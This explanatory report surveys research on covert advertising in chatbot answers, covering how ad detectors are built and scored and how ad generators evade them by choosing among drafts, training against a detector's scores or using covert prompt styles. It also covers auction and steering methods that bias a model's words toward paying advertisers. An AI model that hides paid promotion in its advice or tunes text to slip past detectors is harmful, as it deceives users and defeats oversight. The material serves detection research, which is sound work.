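How hard an ad is to remove depends on how the generator inserted it. In the coffee-maker response, a blocker can delete the last three sentences, as Touché's sample solution does. In the strawberry response, it can delete the seven words about Choc on Choc. An ad in Touché's 2025 slides is harder to remove. For the search "spider man remastered", the original response introduces it as an action-packed game. The version with the ad replaces this description with text about experiencing the story in 4K on a PlayStation 5. Deleting the ad would leave a gap, so the blocker would have to write a new description, and it could get the facts wrong.

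Human annotators rate the rewritten responses from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the question and correctness, and a language model rates them from 0 to 1. None of these criteria directly measures how much of the promotion is left, unless the raters count that under correctness. The teams are given the ad's position, so the task tests only the rewriting. A real blocker would have to rely on its own detector. If that detector mistook an honest recommendation for an ad, the blocker would remove it and rewrite the text around it, and the user couldn't tell that useful advice was missing.

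## What happens when the ad generator can consult a detector

An ad generator that can run a detector can write several drafts, score them all and show the user the one that scores least like an ad. Its developer can also train it on the drafts that scored best. Kim and colleagues tried both for their entry in the 2025 competition, after building a stronger detector. In the first of two runs, this detector found 92% of the ads when the generator did not use its scores, but only 50% to 62% when it did.

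The team stopped without retraining the detector on the ads it had missed. Other researchers have run longer contests on the related task of telling machine-written text from human writing. The makers of web ad blockers had a similar contest years ago.

### Training on harder ads

The team built six versions of its detector, numbered 0.0 to 0.5, all based on DeBERTa. Version 0.0 was trained only on the 2024 ads, which it detected easily. But when the team used a small Qwen2.5 model to insert ads into new answers, version 0.0 detected only 35% of them.

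For versions 0.1 and 0.2, the team added synthetic ads by five language models, which chose or invented a product to suit each answer. The models wrote all the new ads for version 0.1 from one instruction and those for version 0.2 from twelve, which covered approaches such as the hard sell and the soft sell. One of the five models, Qwen2.5, also wrote the test ads, so these detectors had already been trained on its ads.

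Version 0.3 also learned from texts about real products:

1. The team collected Wikipedia pages on products such as cameras, cars and video games, keeping those released since 2000.
2. GPT-4o summarized each page and picked out features worth promoting.
3. It then wrote a short, indirect ad for the product, which could take the form of a personal story or a report of research findings.
4. It also wrote a neutral description of the product, which the team labelled as not an ad.

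A story about a photographer whose camera never failed on a long trip would be an ad, while a paragraph on the same camera's sensor and release date would not. Both texts name the camera, so a detector can't tell them apart by looking for product names.

Version 0.4 was trained on the same kinds of material, but with the examples presented in order of difficulty, as measured using version 0.1, a method called curriculum learning. Version 0.5 was trained the same way, with the Wikipedia examples repeated until they balanced the simpler synthetic ads.

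Detection of the plainly prompted ads rose unevenly, from 34.9% for version 0.0 to 91.9% for version 0.4. Version 0.1 had already reached 86.8%. Using twelve instructions instead of one lowered the rate to 74.0%, adding the Wikipedia texts raised it to 85.3%, and rebalancing in version 0.5 lowered it to 69.4%. Kim and colleagues credit the varied synthetic data and the ordering by difficulty. The ordering may well have helped, since version 0.4 beat version 0.3 by 6.5 points, but the team reports only one model per version, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

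The team calls these figures accuracies, which would normally cover responses with and without ads. Here they almost certainly cover only responses with ads, so they measure recall. The team says a figure of about 50% means that the detector was deceived in about half of cases. Some of version 0.0's scores are also below 20%. If a third of the responses had contained no ads, version 0.0 could have scored that low only by wrongly flagging many of those ad-free responses, which would be odd for a detector that misses most ads.

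Recall doesn't measure false positives, but version 0.4 wrongly flagged only about 1% of organic responses in the competition, so its improvement probably didn't come from flagging more of everything. However, it found just 48% of the competition's ads, even though their makers had never consulted it. Its recall fell about as much on this new collection of ads as it did on ads from a generator set up to evade it.

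### Two ways to use the scores

In the first method, the generator wrote ten drafts of each response and returned the one to which version 0.4 assigned the lowest probability of containing an ad. In the second, the team collected several drafts for each training example, kept the one that version 0.4 rated least likely to contain an ad, and trained the generator to write more like it.

The table shows the share of ads that each detector version found. The generator consulted only version 0.4.

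| Detector version | Plainly prompted ads | Best of ten drafts | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 34.9% | 32.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 86.8% | 54.4% | 66.2% |
| 0.2 | 74.0% | 41.9% | 51.7% |
| 0.3 | 85.3% | 52.3% | 61.3% |
| 0.4 (consulted) | 91.9% | 49.8% | 61.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

The share of ads that version 0.4 of the detector missed rose from 8% to 50% when the generator chose among ten drafts, and to 38% when the team trained the generator instead. In the second run, which used a different sampling setting, the detector missed 11% of the plain ads, 52% of the chosen drafts and 54% of the trained generator's ads. Neither method is clearly better at evasion, but the trained generator is more practical because it doesn't need the detector after training and writes only one draft per answer.

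As with some of the missed ads in the competition, part of the drop may be due to weaker ads, because selecting for low scores favours drafts that barely mention the product. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the chosen drafts still promoted the product and its qualities. They also didn't ask people to look for the ads, and they point out that an ad can get past a detector and still be obvious to a reader.

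### The arithmetic of ten drafts

Most of the drop from 92% to 50% would happen even if the generator learned nothing about hiding ads. It simply gets ten chances. The detector catches the chosen draft only if it would have caught all ten, because the generator returns any draft that passes. If the detector caught each draft independently with probability 0.9185, the chance of catching all ten would be

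0.9185¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

The observed figure was 49.8%, which suggests that when the detector catches one draft of an ad, it is somewhat more likely to catch the others. All ten drafts of an ad share the same question, product and list of qualities. If the product has little to do with the question, every draft may need an awkward change of subject that the detector catches.

A small amount of this clustering is enough to explain the gap. Suppose that for 30% of the ads the detector catches every possible draft, and that for the other 70% it catches each draft with probability 0.884. It would still catch 91.9% of single drafts, but it would catch all ten drafts about 50% of the time:

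0.30 + 0.70 × 0.884¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

The predictions from the two assumptions differ more as the number of drafts grows. With 20 drafts, the detector would find 18% of the ads if every draft were independent, and 36% in the mixed case. In the mixed case, the detection rate would never drop below 30%, however many drafts the generator wrote. The team tested only ten drafts, so its results can't show whether such a minimum exists.

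By the same arithmetic, a detector would need to catch about 99% of single drafts to find 90% of ads when the generator can choose from ten independent drafts. One that catches 80% of single drafts would find only 11%. The ModernBERT token classifier that found 99.8% of familiar ads would still find about 98%, but only if the drafts resembled the ads in its training data, and the generator would probably select ones that didn't.

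### Does it help to keep the detector secret?

Anyone can download version 0.4 from Hugging Face's *ad classifier v0.4* page and consult it. An ad blocker that runs on users' own devices is about as easy to consult. A regulator or an auditor could keep a detector on its own servers, but this would help only if ads chosen to evade one detector don't also evade others.

In Kim and colleagues' results, ads chosen to evade one detector often evaded others too. When the generator consulted version 0.4 to choose among ten drafts, that detector's recall fell by about 42 percentage points. Recall fell by about 32 or 33 points for each of versions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, more than three-quarters as much, although the generator never consulted them. It fell by 22 points for version 0.5 and only 3 for version 0.0. These detectors have the same underlying model and overlapping training data, so one built independently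 might share fewer of their weaknesses.

The trained generator, by contrast, cut version 0.0's recall from 35% to 19%. Perhaps training taught the generator to write more subtly in general, while selection mostly found weaknesses that versions 0.1 to 0.5 share. If so, secrecy would be less useful against a trained generator.

The competition itself came closest to testing a secret detector. The organizers' hidden detector missed 14% of the team's chosen drafts, while version 0.4 had missed 50% in the team's own tests. Secrecy can't be credited with the whole difference, because the hidden detector had better training data, nobody ran it on the team's plainly prompted ads for comparison, and it flagged about half of the team's ad-free answers. One reason for those false alarms may be that the team had asked its model to write every answer in a style that would easily accommodate an ad.

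Research on detecting machine-written text offers a cleaner comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, built an attacker that replaces a small share of the words in a text until a detector classifies it as human-written. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time when it had access to the target detector's verdicts, and 69% of the time when it could consult only a stand-in model. Hiding its verdicts therefore let the detector withstand about 31% of attacks instead of 3%, but it still missed most of the altered texts. The stand-in appears to have learned from the same data as the target, so an attacker with less suitable data might do worse.

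Keeping a detector's inner workings secret also offers little protection if an attacker can query it enough times. Li and colleagues' attacker used only the detector's verdicts, with an average of 63 queries per text. A regulator that kept its detector offline, or limited the number of queries, would give a generator much less feedback.

Secrecy can even hurt the owner of a classifier, at least in theory. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study cases such as credit scoring, where applicants change what they report in order to get a better result. They define the price of opacity as

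price of opacity = error when the rule is hidden − error when the rule is public

Both errors are for a classifier designed to withstand gaming by anticipating how applicants will respond to it. Applicants who have to guess the rule are harder to predict, so hiding it can increase the classifier's error. When it does, the owner should publish the rule. Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which hiding the rule always increases the error.

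*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) reaches a similar result for classifiers that change over time. People who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. In one case, hiding the rule multiplies the bound on the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weights, which is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. These are worst-case results, and they may not apply well to ads. In credit scoring, reliable borrowers also adapt to the rule and can suffer if they guess wrong, whereas most organic answers aren't written with an ad detector in mind.

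### When the detector trains against the generator

Kim and colleagues call their approach co-evolution, but they ran only one round. They trained the detector's later versions on synthetic ads made in advance, not on ads that had evaded an earlier version. A second round would retrain version 0.4 on the ads it missed, then let the generator consult the new version.

Li and colleagues did run repeated rounds, on machine-written text. In each training step:

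1. The attacker picks the words that seem to matter most to the detector and replaces them one at a time, checking the verdict after each change.
2. If the attack succeeds, it restores any original word it can without being caught.
3. The detector trains on the original and the altered text, both labelled as machine-written.
4. The attacker learns from the detector's output which words to target next.

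Before this training, the attacker got past an ordinary fine-tuned detector 96.6% of the time. Against the detector it had trained with, which it could still query, it succeeded 46.1% of the time and needed about three times as many queries. Averaged over all the attacks tested, including paraphrasing and deliberate typos, the success rate fell from 45.2% to 5.5%. If ads behaved similarly, retraining would recover much of the lost recall, but not all of it.

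Those main results count only evasion, so they don't show how often the detector mistook human writing for a machine's. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) compared Li and colleagues' method with other detectors, giving each only 32 to 256 labelled examples. On the hardest of their four collections, with 32 examples, the method had an accuracy of 54% and an F1 of 0.66. A detector that flagged every text would get 50% and 0.67 on a test split evenly between human and machine writing. With so few examples, training against an attacker had apparently produced a detector that flagged almost everything.

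Duan and colleagues' own method also alternates between attacker and detector, but its attacker rewrites whole passages. A stand-in detector picks the most human-looking and the most machine-like text from a growing pool, and the attacker uses the first as an example to imitate and the second as an example to avoid. The detector learns from each rewrite, which then joins the pool. To keep training stable, the detector gives less weight to rewrites than to original texts, and it also learns to represent texts with the same label similarly.

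This detector reached an average F1 of 0.94, and four existing attacks succeeded against it 10% of the time on average. It needed more examples on the hardest collection, where accuracy rose from 79% with 32 examples to 92% with 256. These results are encouraging for ad detection, where a developer may have only a few confirmed examples of a new style. But the same work shows that defences can become outdated quickly. Earlier detectors trained against an attacker, including Li and colleagues', had close to chance performance against a stronger attack that rewrites text to sound human when they had only 64 examples to learn from.

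Detecting machine-written text is an imperfect guide to detecting ads. Both methods judge whole documents, while an ad may be a single sentence in an answer written entirely by a machine. However, an attacker who wants text to look human can change almost any word, while an ad generator has to keep the product's name and some reason to want it, which a detector can look for.

### The earlier contest over web ad blockers

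Ordinary web ad blockers use lists of known ad addresses and pieces of page code, so publishers and ad networks keep changing both. Facebook, for example, repeatedly altered the hidden code behind its "Sponsored" label. Developers hoped to avoid this problem with perceptual ad blockers, which analyze the page as a user sees it. An advertiser can easily change an address, but changing an ad's appearance might spoil the ad. *Percival* (2019) describes one such blocker, an image classifier that its developers built into two commercial browsers.

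In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) showed that advertisers could evade image-based detectors with changes users wouldn't notice. They tested seven detectors, including the one from *Percival*, and evaded each of them 95% to 100% of the time by adjusting pixels slightly or adding a few transparent rows to a logo. One faint pattern laid over a whole web page hid all the ads in their test pages from a detector that had found 24 of 30 without it. They could also make detectors mistake harmless parts of a page for ads, which lets a publisher find out who is using a blocker.

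Tramèr and colleagues thought the blockers were at a lasting disadvantage. A blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertiser can download it and take their time preparing an attack, while the blocker has to decide almost instantly. Hiding its code would help little, because an attacker can learn from its decisions or build a copy. Retraining the blocker takes more resources than creating a new attack, and probably won't protect against the next one. Much of this applies to an ad blocker for chatbots. The main difference is that people read the words an ad generator changes, whereas they can't see a tiny change in a pixel's colour.

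Some developers later switched from analysing images to analysing page structure. eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, explains in *Project Moonshot* that it took up machine learning because advertisers get around its filter lists, which people have to keep repairing. According to WeAreDevelopers' *Shoot for the moon*, a summary of a talk on ad detection, the team found image recognition inefficient and switched to analysing page code, using labelled examples from 250,000 web pages.

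Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *WebGraph*, went further and looked at what ads do. They first attacked AdGraph, a detector that relied heavily on web addresses. Advertisers who disguised their addresses as part of the host site, with that site's help, evaded it 97% of the time. Their replacement detector ignores addresses and follows the flow of information, such as when a script stores an identifier in the browser or passes it to another company. Advertisers find these actions harder to disguise because tracking depends on them. Evasion fell to about 8%, with similar accuracy on ordinary pages.

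Image-based ad blocking has since returned. Hugging Face's *Minus v0.1* page describes a browser extension that uses a 450-million-parameter model to classify parts of a page as ads or not. The extension keeps working when advertisers change their web addresses, but that is an easier test than the altered images Tramèr and colleagues used.

An ad blocker has very little behaviour to track when a chatbot's answer contains a covert ad, because the ad may contain no link, store nothing in the browser and contact no other company.

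## How detectors fare when the ad's style or the model changes

A developer can get ads past a detector without testing them against it. Asking for a different kind of ad, or switching to a newer language model, makes the ads look less like the ones the detector was trained on. In March 2026, Heineking and colleagues published a systematic test of such changes. Most of their seven detectors missed many more ads after the changes, and in the hardest tests the share found by a random forest fell from 91% to 43%. But a token classifier based on ModernBERT still found about 99% in every test.

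### Four styles of ad

Heineking and colleagues combined two distinctions from marketing research. An ad can be overt or covert, and it can appeal to emotion or to reason. An emotional ad offers a feeling or a small story, while a rational one gives facts such as size or price. These invented examples show how each style might look for the Bird & Blend bottle in the coffee answer:

| | Emotional | Rational |
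|---|---|---|
| Overt | Treat yourself to slow summer mornings! You'll adore the gorgeous blue Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. | The Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. is the smartest buy of all, with a large 750 ml capacity and tea tools included. |
| Covert | Some people like to take a quiet moment outdoors with the Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. | Brewing in the container you drink from saves washing up, and the Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. holds 750 ml. |

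The researchers wrote one prompt for each style, as an advertiser trying to get around an ad blocker would. In the covert-rational prompt, they told the model to add a short, subtle promotion with rational reasons and to disguise it as smoothly as possible. The model could mention one or two of the product's selling points, but only where they suited the context. It could not begin the promotion with "consider", "for those", "however", "many" or "such as". Hundreds of the 2024 ads had been recognizable by the phrase "for those who". The researchers revised the prompts several times to remove repeated phrases and make the styles more distinct.

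### Nine new sets of ads

The seven detectors were three sentence-pair classifiers like those of Schmidt and colleagues, two token classifiers, the random forest and the SVM. All were trained on Heineking and colleagues' 2025 data set.

The reference test set has 1,904 responses with ads. The researchers made nine new versions of it:

- four with the new prompts and the old language models
- one with the old prompts and new language models
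- four with the new prompts and new language models

The new models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, two versions of Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Groq, which hosted several of the old models, had withdrawn some of them by then, so the researchers replaced those with closely related models. In the sets meant to change only the prompt, the model therefore changes slightly too.

Everything else stayed the same, including the 4,316 organic responses, so a detector's false-positive rate couldn't change. A detector could do worse only by missing more ads.

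### Reading an odds ratio

To compare two test sets, Heineking and colleagues used the odds of detection, meaning the number of ads found for each ad missed. On the reference set, the MiniLM sentence classifier found 1,785 ads and missed 119. When new models wrote covert-emotional ads, it found 1,355 and missed 549:

odds ratio = (1355/549) / (1785/119) = 2.47 / 15 = 0.165

MiniLM found about two and a half ads for each one it missed, down from 15. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 0.20, well below the value of 1 that would mean no change, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

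MiniLM's odds of finding an ad fell to about one-sixth, but its recall fell by only about a quarter, from 94% to 71%. This difference between odds and recall matters even more for a very good detector. On the same ads, the ModernBERT token classifier missed 22 instead of 3. Its odds ratio of about 0.135 is lower than MiniLM's, even though it missed only 19 more ads, compared with 430 more for MiniLM.

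Testing seven detectors on nine new test sets gives 63 comparisons, and about three would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed, so the researchers applied a correction designed to keep false findings to about 5% of the significant ones. They didn't pair each new ad with its counterpart for the same product in the same response, which probably makes their test a little too cautious.

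Calling a detector robust whenever its losses aren't significant is fairly lenient if the detector starts out almost perfect. On covert-rational ads by the old models, for example, the ModernBERT token classifier missed about 10 ads instead of 3, but the difference didn't count as significant.

### Which detectors lost ads

In 46 of the 63 comparisons, the detector found significantly fewer ads than on the reference set. It found significantly more in seven, all with overt-emotional ads, and the other ten showed no significant difference. The table gives the share of ads that each detector found when the researchers changed the models, the prompt or both:

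| Detector | Reference ads | Old prompts, new models | Covert-rational, old models | Covert-rational, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, token | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BERT, token | 98.3% | 97.9% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pair | 97.7% | 96.2% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pair | 93.8% | 87.1% | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pair | 92.6% | 89.7% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
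| Random forest, sentence | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.1% | 43.0% |
| SVM, sentence | 81.2% | 70.3% | 53.9% | 50.8% |

The SVM lost less than the random forest, but it finds 51% of the ads while flagging 40% of organic responses, which is not much better than flagging responses at random. MPNet's false-positive rate is about 0.3%, so its warnings would still be reliable, but it missed two ads in five. A fine-tuned MPNet had the same weakness in the 2025 competition.

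Whether an ad was overt or covert made the most consistent difference to detection. Heineking and colleagues compared overt and covert ads that had the same appeal and came from the same set of models. The overt ads were easier to find in all 28 comparisons, significantly so in 26. Judging by the recall figures, the other two comparisons both involve the ModernBERT token classifier, which missed hardly any ads by the old models in either style.

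Emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons. Heineking and colleagues suggest that telling an emotional story takes extra vocabulary, which gives detectors more signal. That would help explain why the detectors based on small language models did well on overt-emotional ads. The ModernBERT token classifier found all 1,904 that the old models wrote.

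Ads by the new models were harder to find in 17 of 28 comparisons. Heineking and colleagues suggest that the new models may be better at following an instruction to be covert, or that their ads may lack some of the patterns the detectors had learned. The results with the old prompts at least partly support the second explanation. Those prompts specified things like the ad's position or a call to action, not how covert the ad should be, yet the random forest's recall fell from 91% to 72% when the new models used them. When the ads were already covert-rational, switching to the new models lowered the random forest's recall by only another three points, perhaps because most of the telltale words had gone.

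Heineking and colleagues treat the lower detection rates as evidence that their covert prompts worked. This is a reasonable check on the prompts, but it doesn't show that people would also find these ads harder to notice. The covert-rational prompt also asked for a short promotion, so some of the drop may be due to length. A one-line mention contains less promotional text for a detector to identify than three enthusiastic sentences, even if a reader would recognize both as advertising.

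### Why the token classifiers held up

Larger detectors generally did better, but size doesn't explain the gap between token and sentence classifiers. On covert-rational ads by new models, the MPNet sentence classifier found 59% and the BERT token classifier found 91%, though both have about 110 million parameters. MPNet did slightly worse than MiniLM, which is about a fifth of its size. ModernBERT, with about 150 million parameters in both forms, found 81% as a sentence classifier and 99% as a token classifier.

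Heineking and colleagues think the reason is that only the token classifiers receive the whole response. A prompt that asks for a smooth transition targets the cue that a sentence-pair classifier relies on, and the classifier has no access to cues elsewhere in the response.

The random forest has even less context, because it can't identify what a word refers to. "Large" and "holds" could refer to an advertised bottle or to one of the coffee makers the search engine recommended. A word-based detector therefore has little to detect when a covert ad uses the same plain vocabulary as the rest of the answer.

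But the token classifiers also had more detailed training labels, which marked the words belonging to the ad, whereas the sentence-pair classifiers' labels showed only whether a pair contained an ad. To separate the effect of context from that of the labels, researchers could train ModernBERT on whole responses with a single yes-or-no label for each. If it did as well as the token classifier, context would be enough to explain the advantage. If it did worse, the detailed labels would matter too, and they are harder to get for real ads than for ads that researchers insert themselves.

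### Marking the exact words

Even the best detector had trouble marking where the ad was. Under Heineking and colleagues' all-or-nothing scoring, the ModernBERT token classifier's F1 fell from 0.798 on the reference ads to 0.691 on covert-rational ads by the new models, and BERT's fell from 0.726 to 0.595. Almost all of ModernBERT's drop came from the prompt, since its F1 was already 0.694 on covert-rational ads by the old models.

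To detect an ad, a detector needs only enough evidence that the text contains one. To mark the ad exactly, it must find where every piece begins and ends, and one extra word at either end counts as a failure. Covert ads probably make this harder because they blend into the surrounding advice. In the covert-rational example about the bottle, the first half of the sentence is a sensible remark about washing up that any assistant might make. The remark is part of the ad only because the generator added it to lead up to the product.

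The researchers also counted the responses in which a detector marked every piece of the ad correctly. Both token classifiers did so significantly less often for covert-rational ads, whichever models wrote them. ModernBERT also did worse on covert-emotional ads and on overt-emotional ads by the new models, although it reliably detected that those overt ads were present.

A blocker could avoid some of these errors by deleting whole sentences. Touché's data mark both the exact characters of each ad and the full sentences that contain them. But in the answer about chocolate-covered strawberries, deleting the full sentence would also remove the reply to the user's question.

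### Combining detectors

Several detectors can do better together than alone if they miss different ads. To measure how far two detectors miss the same ones, Heineking and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = ads that both detectors miss / ads that at least one of them misses

The overlap score is 1 if two detectors always miss the same ads and 0 if they never do. The highest average was 0.452, for MiniLM and MPNet. A detector's misses usually overlapped most with those of another detector of the same type, and the random forest's misses were most like the SVM's. The exception was the BERT token classifier, whose misses were most like those of the ModernBERT sentence classifier.

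Even with an average overlap of 0.452 between the ads MiniLM and MPNet miss, combining the two could improve detection somewhat. Of the 1,904 covert-rational ads by the new models, MiniLM missed about 710 and MPNet about 777. If the average overlap applied here, both would miss about 460 of the same ads. A blocker that flagged a response whenever either detector did would then find 76% of the ads, compared with 63% for MiniLM alone. It would wrongly flag at most 1.3% of organic responses, the sum of the two detectors' false-positive rates. But the overlap is probably higher than average on hard ads, so the real gain would be smaller. The ModernBERT token classifier alone still does much better than this pair.

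Detectors can also be combined by requiring them to agree. In *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, Madani, Georg and Ross trained separate classifiers on very different kinds of evidence, such as a video's text, sound and images. When very high precision was required, combining the classifiers' outputs found substantially more true positives than any one of them did, or than a single classifier trained on all the evidence. This works because classifiers with unrelated errors rarely raise the same false alarm. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of organic responses and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.25%, so each could use a lower threshold.

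All seven ad detectors read the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be this independent. A chatbot provider could add a different kind of evidence, for instance by checking whether an outsider's product appears in any of the documents the system retrieved, which a blocker on the user's phone usually can't do.

### What a phone can run

The detectors that cope best with new ads also need the most computing resources. At four bytes per parameter, ModernBERT takes up about 600 megabytes and MiniLM about 90. Developers can shrink both to a quarter of that by storing each parameter in one byte, usually with little loss of accuracy. At that size, both are small for a recent high-end phone, but a blocker also has to work on older and cheaper phones and check every answer without draining the battery. Heineking and colleagues warn that users' devices may not be powerful enough to run blockers.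 They compared the detectors' accuracy but not their speed, memory use or power consumption, so it is unclear how much more ModernBERT would demand of a device.

The random forest would run on almost any device, and Heineking and colleagues think it could still be useful for ads like the ones it was trained on. It would be a poor choice for new styles. If 2% of answers contained a covert-rational ad written by one of the new models, it would miss more than half of those ads, and about six in seven of its warnings would be false.

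A blocker could run the random forest first and ModernBERT only on the responses it flags. This would save power, but ModernBERT would never check the ads the random forest missed, so together they would find at most 43% of these ads. Lowering the random forest's threshold would send more ads to ModernBERT, but also more organic responses. Sending every answer to a server would avoid the hardware problem but would show the user's conversations to another company.

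Frequent updates might also keep a small detector useful. Web ad blockers already work this way, and according to AdGuard's *Google’s Gemini blocked billions of bad ads. That’s good news*, AI has not so far replaced their traditional filter rules. The developer of a chatbot ad blocker could prompt each new language model for ads in several styles, retrain the random forest on them and release the new version. Heineking and colleagues measured how much performance dropped without retraining any detector on the new ads. A retrained random forest would probably learn the phrases the new models use most, but it might recover less on covert-rational ads, which contain fewer distinctive words.

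### How far ModernBERT's result carries over

ModernBERT still found 99% of ads after the prompt and model changed, but this test doesn't show how well it would find ads designed to evade it. The researchers revised their prompts to vary the wording and sharpen the styles, and didn't search for drafts that ModernBERT would miss. When Kim and colleagues' generator used a detector, the share of ads found fell from 92% to about half.

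ModernBERT starts from a stronger position than that detector. If a generator could choose among ten independent drafts, and ModernBERT caught 98.9% of single drafts, it would still catch about 90% of the chosen ones:

0.989¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The change in style and model barely affects detection when the generator writes a single draft. If the generator could try ten drafts per ad, however, about one ad in ten would get past the detector, compared with about one in fifty for familiar ads. A generator trained on ModernBERT's outputs might evade detection more often, but no one has published such a test.

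The new ads also had much in common with the old ones. Each promoted one product from a named advertiser, taken from the same collection, and the prompts required the model to mention the advertiser if its name differed from the product's. A detector could learn to recognize that combination in any style. ModernBERT may also still be detecting the change of author between the answer and the ad, which rewording doesn't necessarily hide.

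Keeping the organic responses fixed made the comparison clean, but in practice those responses also change when an assistant switches models. A newer model may write organic answers with more headings or more enthusiasm about the products it lists. The detectors might then raise more false alarms, which this test couldn't measure. The models that wrote the new ads were either small versions of GPT-5 or models that anyone can download, and much stronger ones have come out since.

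Heineking and colleagues acknowledge that every ad was inserted into a finished answer. They included token classifiers partly because they expected these to work better when the promotion is spread through the whole response, with no separate passage to find. They haven't tested this yet, but plan to study answers that a model writes with a bias towards the advertiser from the start. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) describes such a system, in which advertisers influence the answer token by token as the model writes it.

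## Ads mixed into the model's choice of words

Researchers have also designed ad methods in which the provider changes how likely the model is to produce certain words, replies or brand names. The model writes the promotion and the advice together, so no passage is added afterwards. Heineking and colleagues point out that the entire response may then come from a distribution biased towards advertisers.

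Mixing ads into the model's choice of words removes some of the cues that detectors use. There may be no break for a sentence-pair classifier to find, and no change of author if one model writes everything. Training data for a token classifier also becomes difficult to label, because nobody can mark where the ad begins when a payment makes every word of an answer slightly more or less likely.

### Bids on words and on whole replies

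A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system draws one at random. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, let advertisers bid to influence this draw. Each advertiser brings its own language model, and the auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

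q(t) = Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability advertiser i's model assigns to token t, and bᵢ is that advertiser's bid. Suppose an airline bids 3 and its model assigns "fly" a probability of 0.6, while a resort bids 1 and its model assigns "fly" 0.1. The auction then picks "fly" with probability (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4, or 0.475.

Dütting and colleagues tried this on a modified version of Google's Bard, with an invented airline and resort in Hawaii. When the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%, the text advertised both companies. At 25%, it advertised only the resort. With two competing hotels, each text promoted just one, but when the bids were nearly equal, the text sometimes named a hotel that didn't exist, such as "Gamma Resort", which combined the names of Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort.

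The auction is meant for a space set aside for commercial content, so these ads needn't be covert. But if one of the models were the provider's ad-free model, the same formula would mix advertising into ordinary advice.

Bidding word by word is risky for advertisers. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, imagine one that pays for every word of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii, up to "book via", and then loses the auction for the next word, which would have been its name. In their own system, MOSAIC, advertisers influence the choice between whole replies:

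1. A model that has short descriptions of the advertisers writes several candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser's scoring function gives every candidate a value.
3. The system draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high total values and those that the ad-free model would be likely to write.

As the number of candidates grows, the probability of reply y to question x approaches

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(Σ rᵢ(x, y) / τ)

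where π_ref is the ad-free model, rᵢ is the value to advertiser i, and τ sets how closely the provider sticks to the ad-free model. Take two replies that the ad-free model is equally likely to write, one of them worth 1 more to the advertisers. With τ at 2, the system is 1.6 times as likely to choose the more valuable reply. With τ at 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely.

In their example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online and gets a list of methods. The item on online lessons names the platform MusicMastery, and the next item, on interactive tools, names InstaTune. Both companies are advertisers, presented as examples of the advice. Kim and colleagues' generator also chose among drafts, but it picked the one least likely to be detected. A provider could easily combine the two methods by adding a detector's score to the advertisers' values.

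*Token-Level Advertising* goes back to influencing single tokens. For each token, the system picks an advertiser at random and draws the token from a version of the ad-free model adjusted to favour that advertiser. Advertisers whose version gave the chosen token a high probability then have a better chance of being picked for the next one. When the answer is complete, the system draws a winner, who pays and gets a link. The researchers tested this on workout, vacation and car queries from the 2024 collection of generated native ads, but did not include a detector in their main results.

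Mixing an ad into the model's choice of words can change the text more than editing one into a finished answer. The researchers penalize departures from the ad-free model, and their published averages imply a penalty of about 0.34 for their method, compared with 0.23 for editing. Their method also gave advertisers about twice as much value. The larger departure might make the mixed text easier to tell apart from organic text for someone with access to the ad-free model, even though the ad isn't visibly separate from the rest of the answer.

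### Training the model to favour advertisers

A provider can also build the preference for advertisers into the model itself. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, who work for the Chinese retail group Alibaba, train a small Qwen model whose prompt lists 100 real ads with their current bids. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions and includes some of the ads.
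2. Another language model plays the user and decides which ads to click.
3. A click predictor learns from these decisions.
4. The model writes five answers to each question, and training makes the best one more likely and clearly worse ones less likely.

The best answer is the one with the highest reward:

reward = Σ bᵢ × (predicted probability of a click on ad i) − penalty

The penalty applies to answers with too many ads or badly formatted ads. Before training, an advertiser's bid had no meaningful effect on its clicks, but after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

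In the same simulation, the trained model earned 60% more per question than MOSAIC with fewer ads per answer (2.4 instead of 3.3). Simulated users clicked on 76% of its ads, compared with 55% of MOSAIC's. If real users behaved the same way, a provider could earn more from fewer ads, and a detector would have less promotional text to find in each answer.

These ads would be trivial to detect because Zhao and colleagues had the model put each ad's title between @ signs, followed by an ID number. The researchers leave freely worded ads to future work. The closest case anyone has tested against a detector is the generator in *JU-NLP at Touché*, which also learned from ranked answers. The competition's detector missed 28% of its ads.

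### Steering towards a brand name

Retraining a model whenever the advertisers change is expensive. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, leave the model as it is and change its probabilities while it writes:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) × exp(b)

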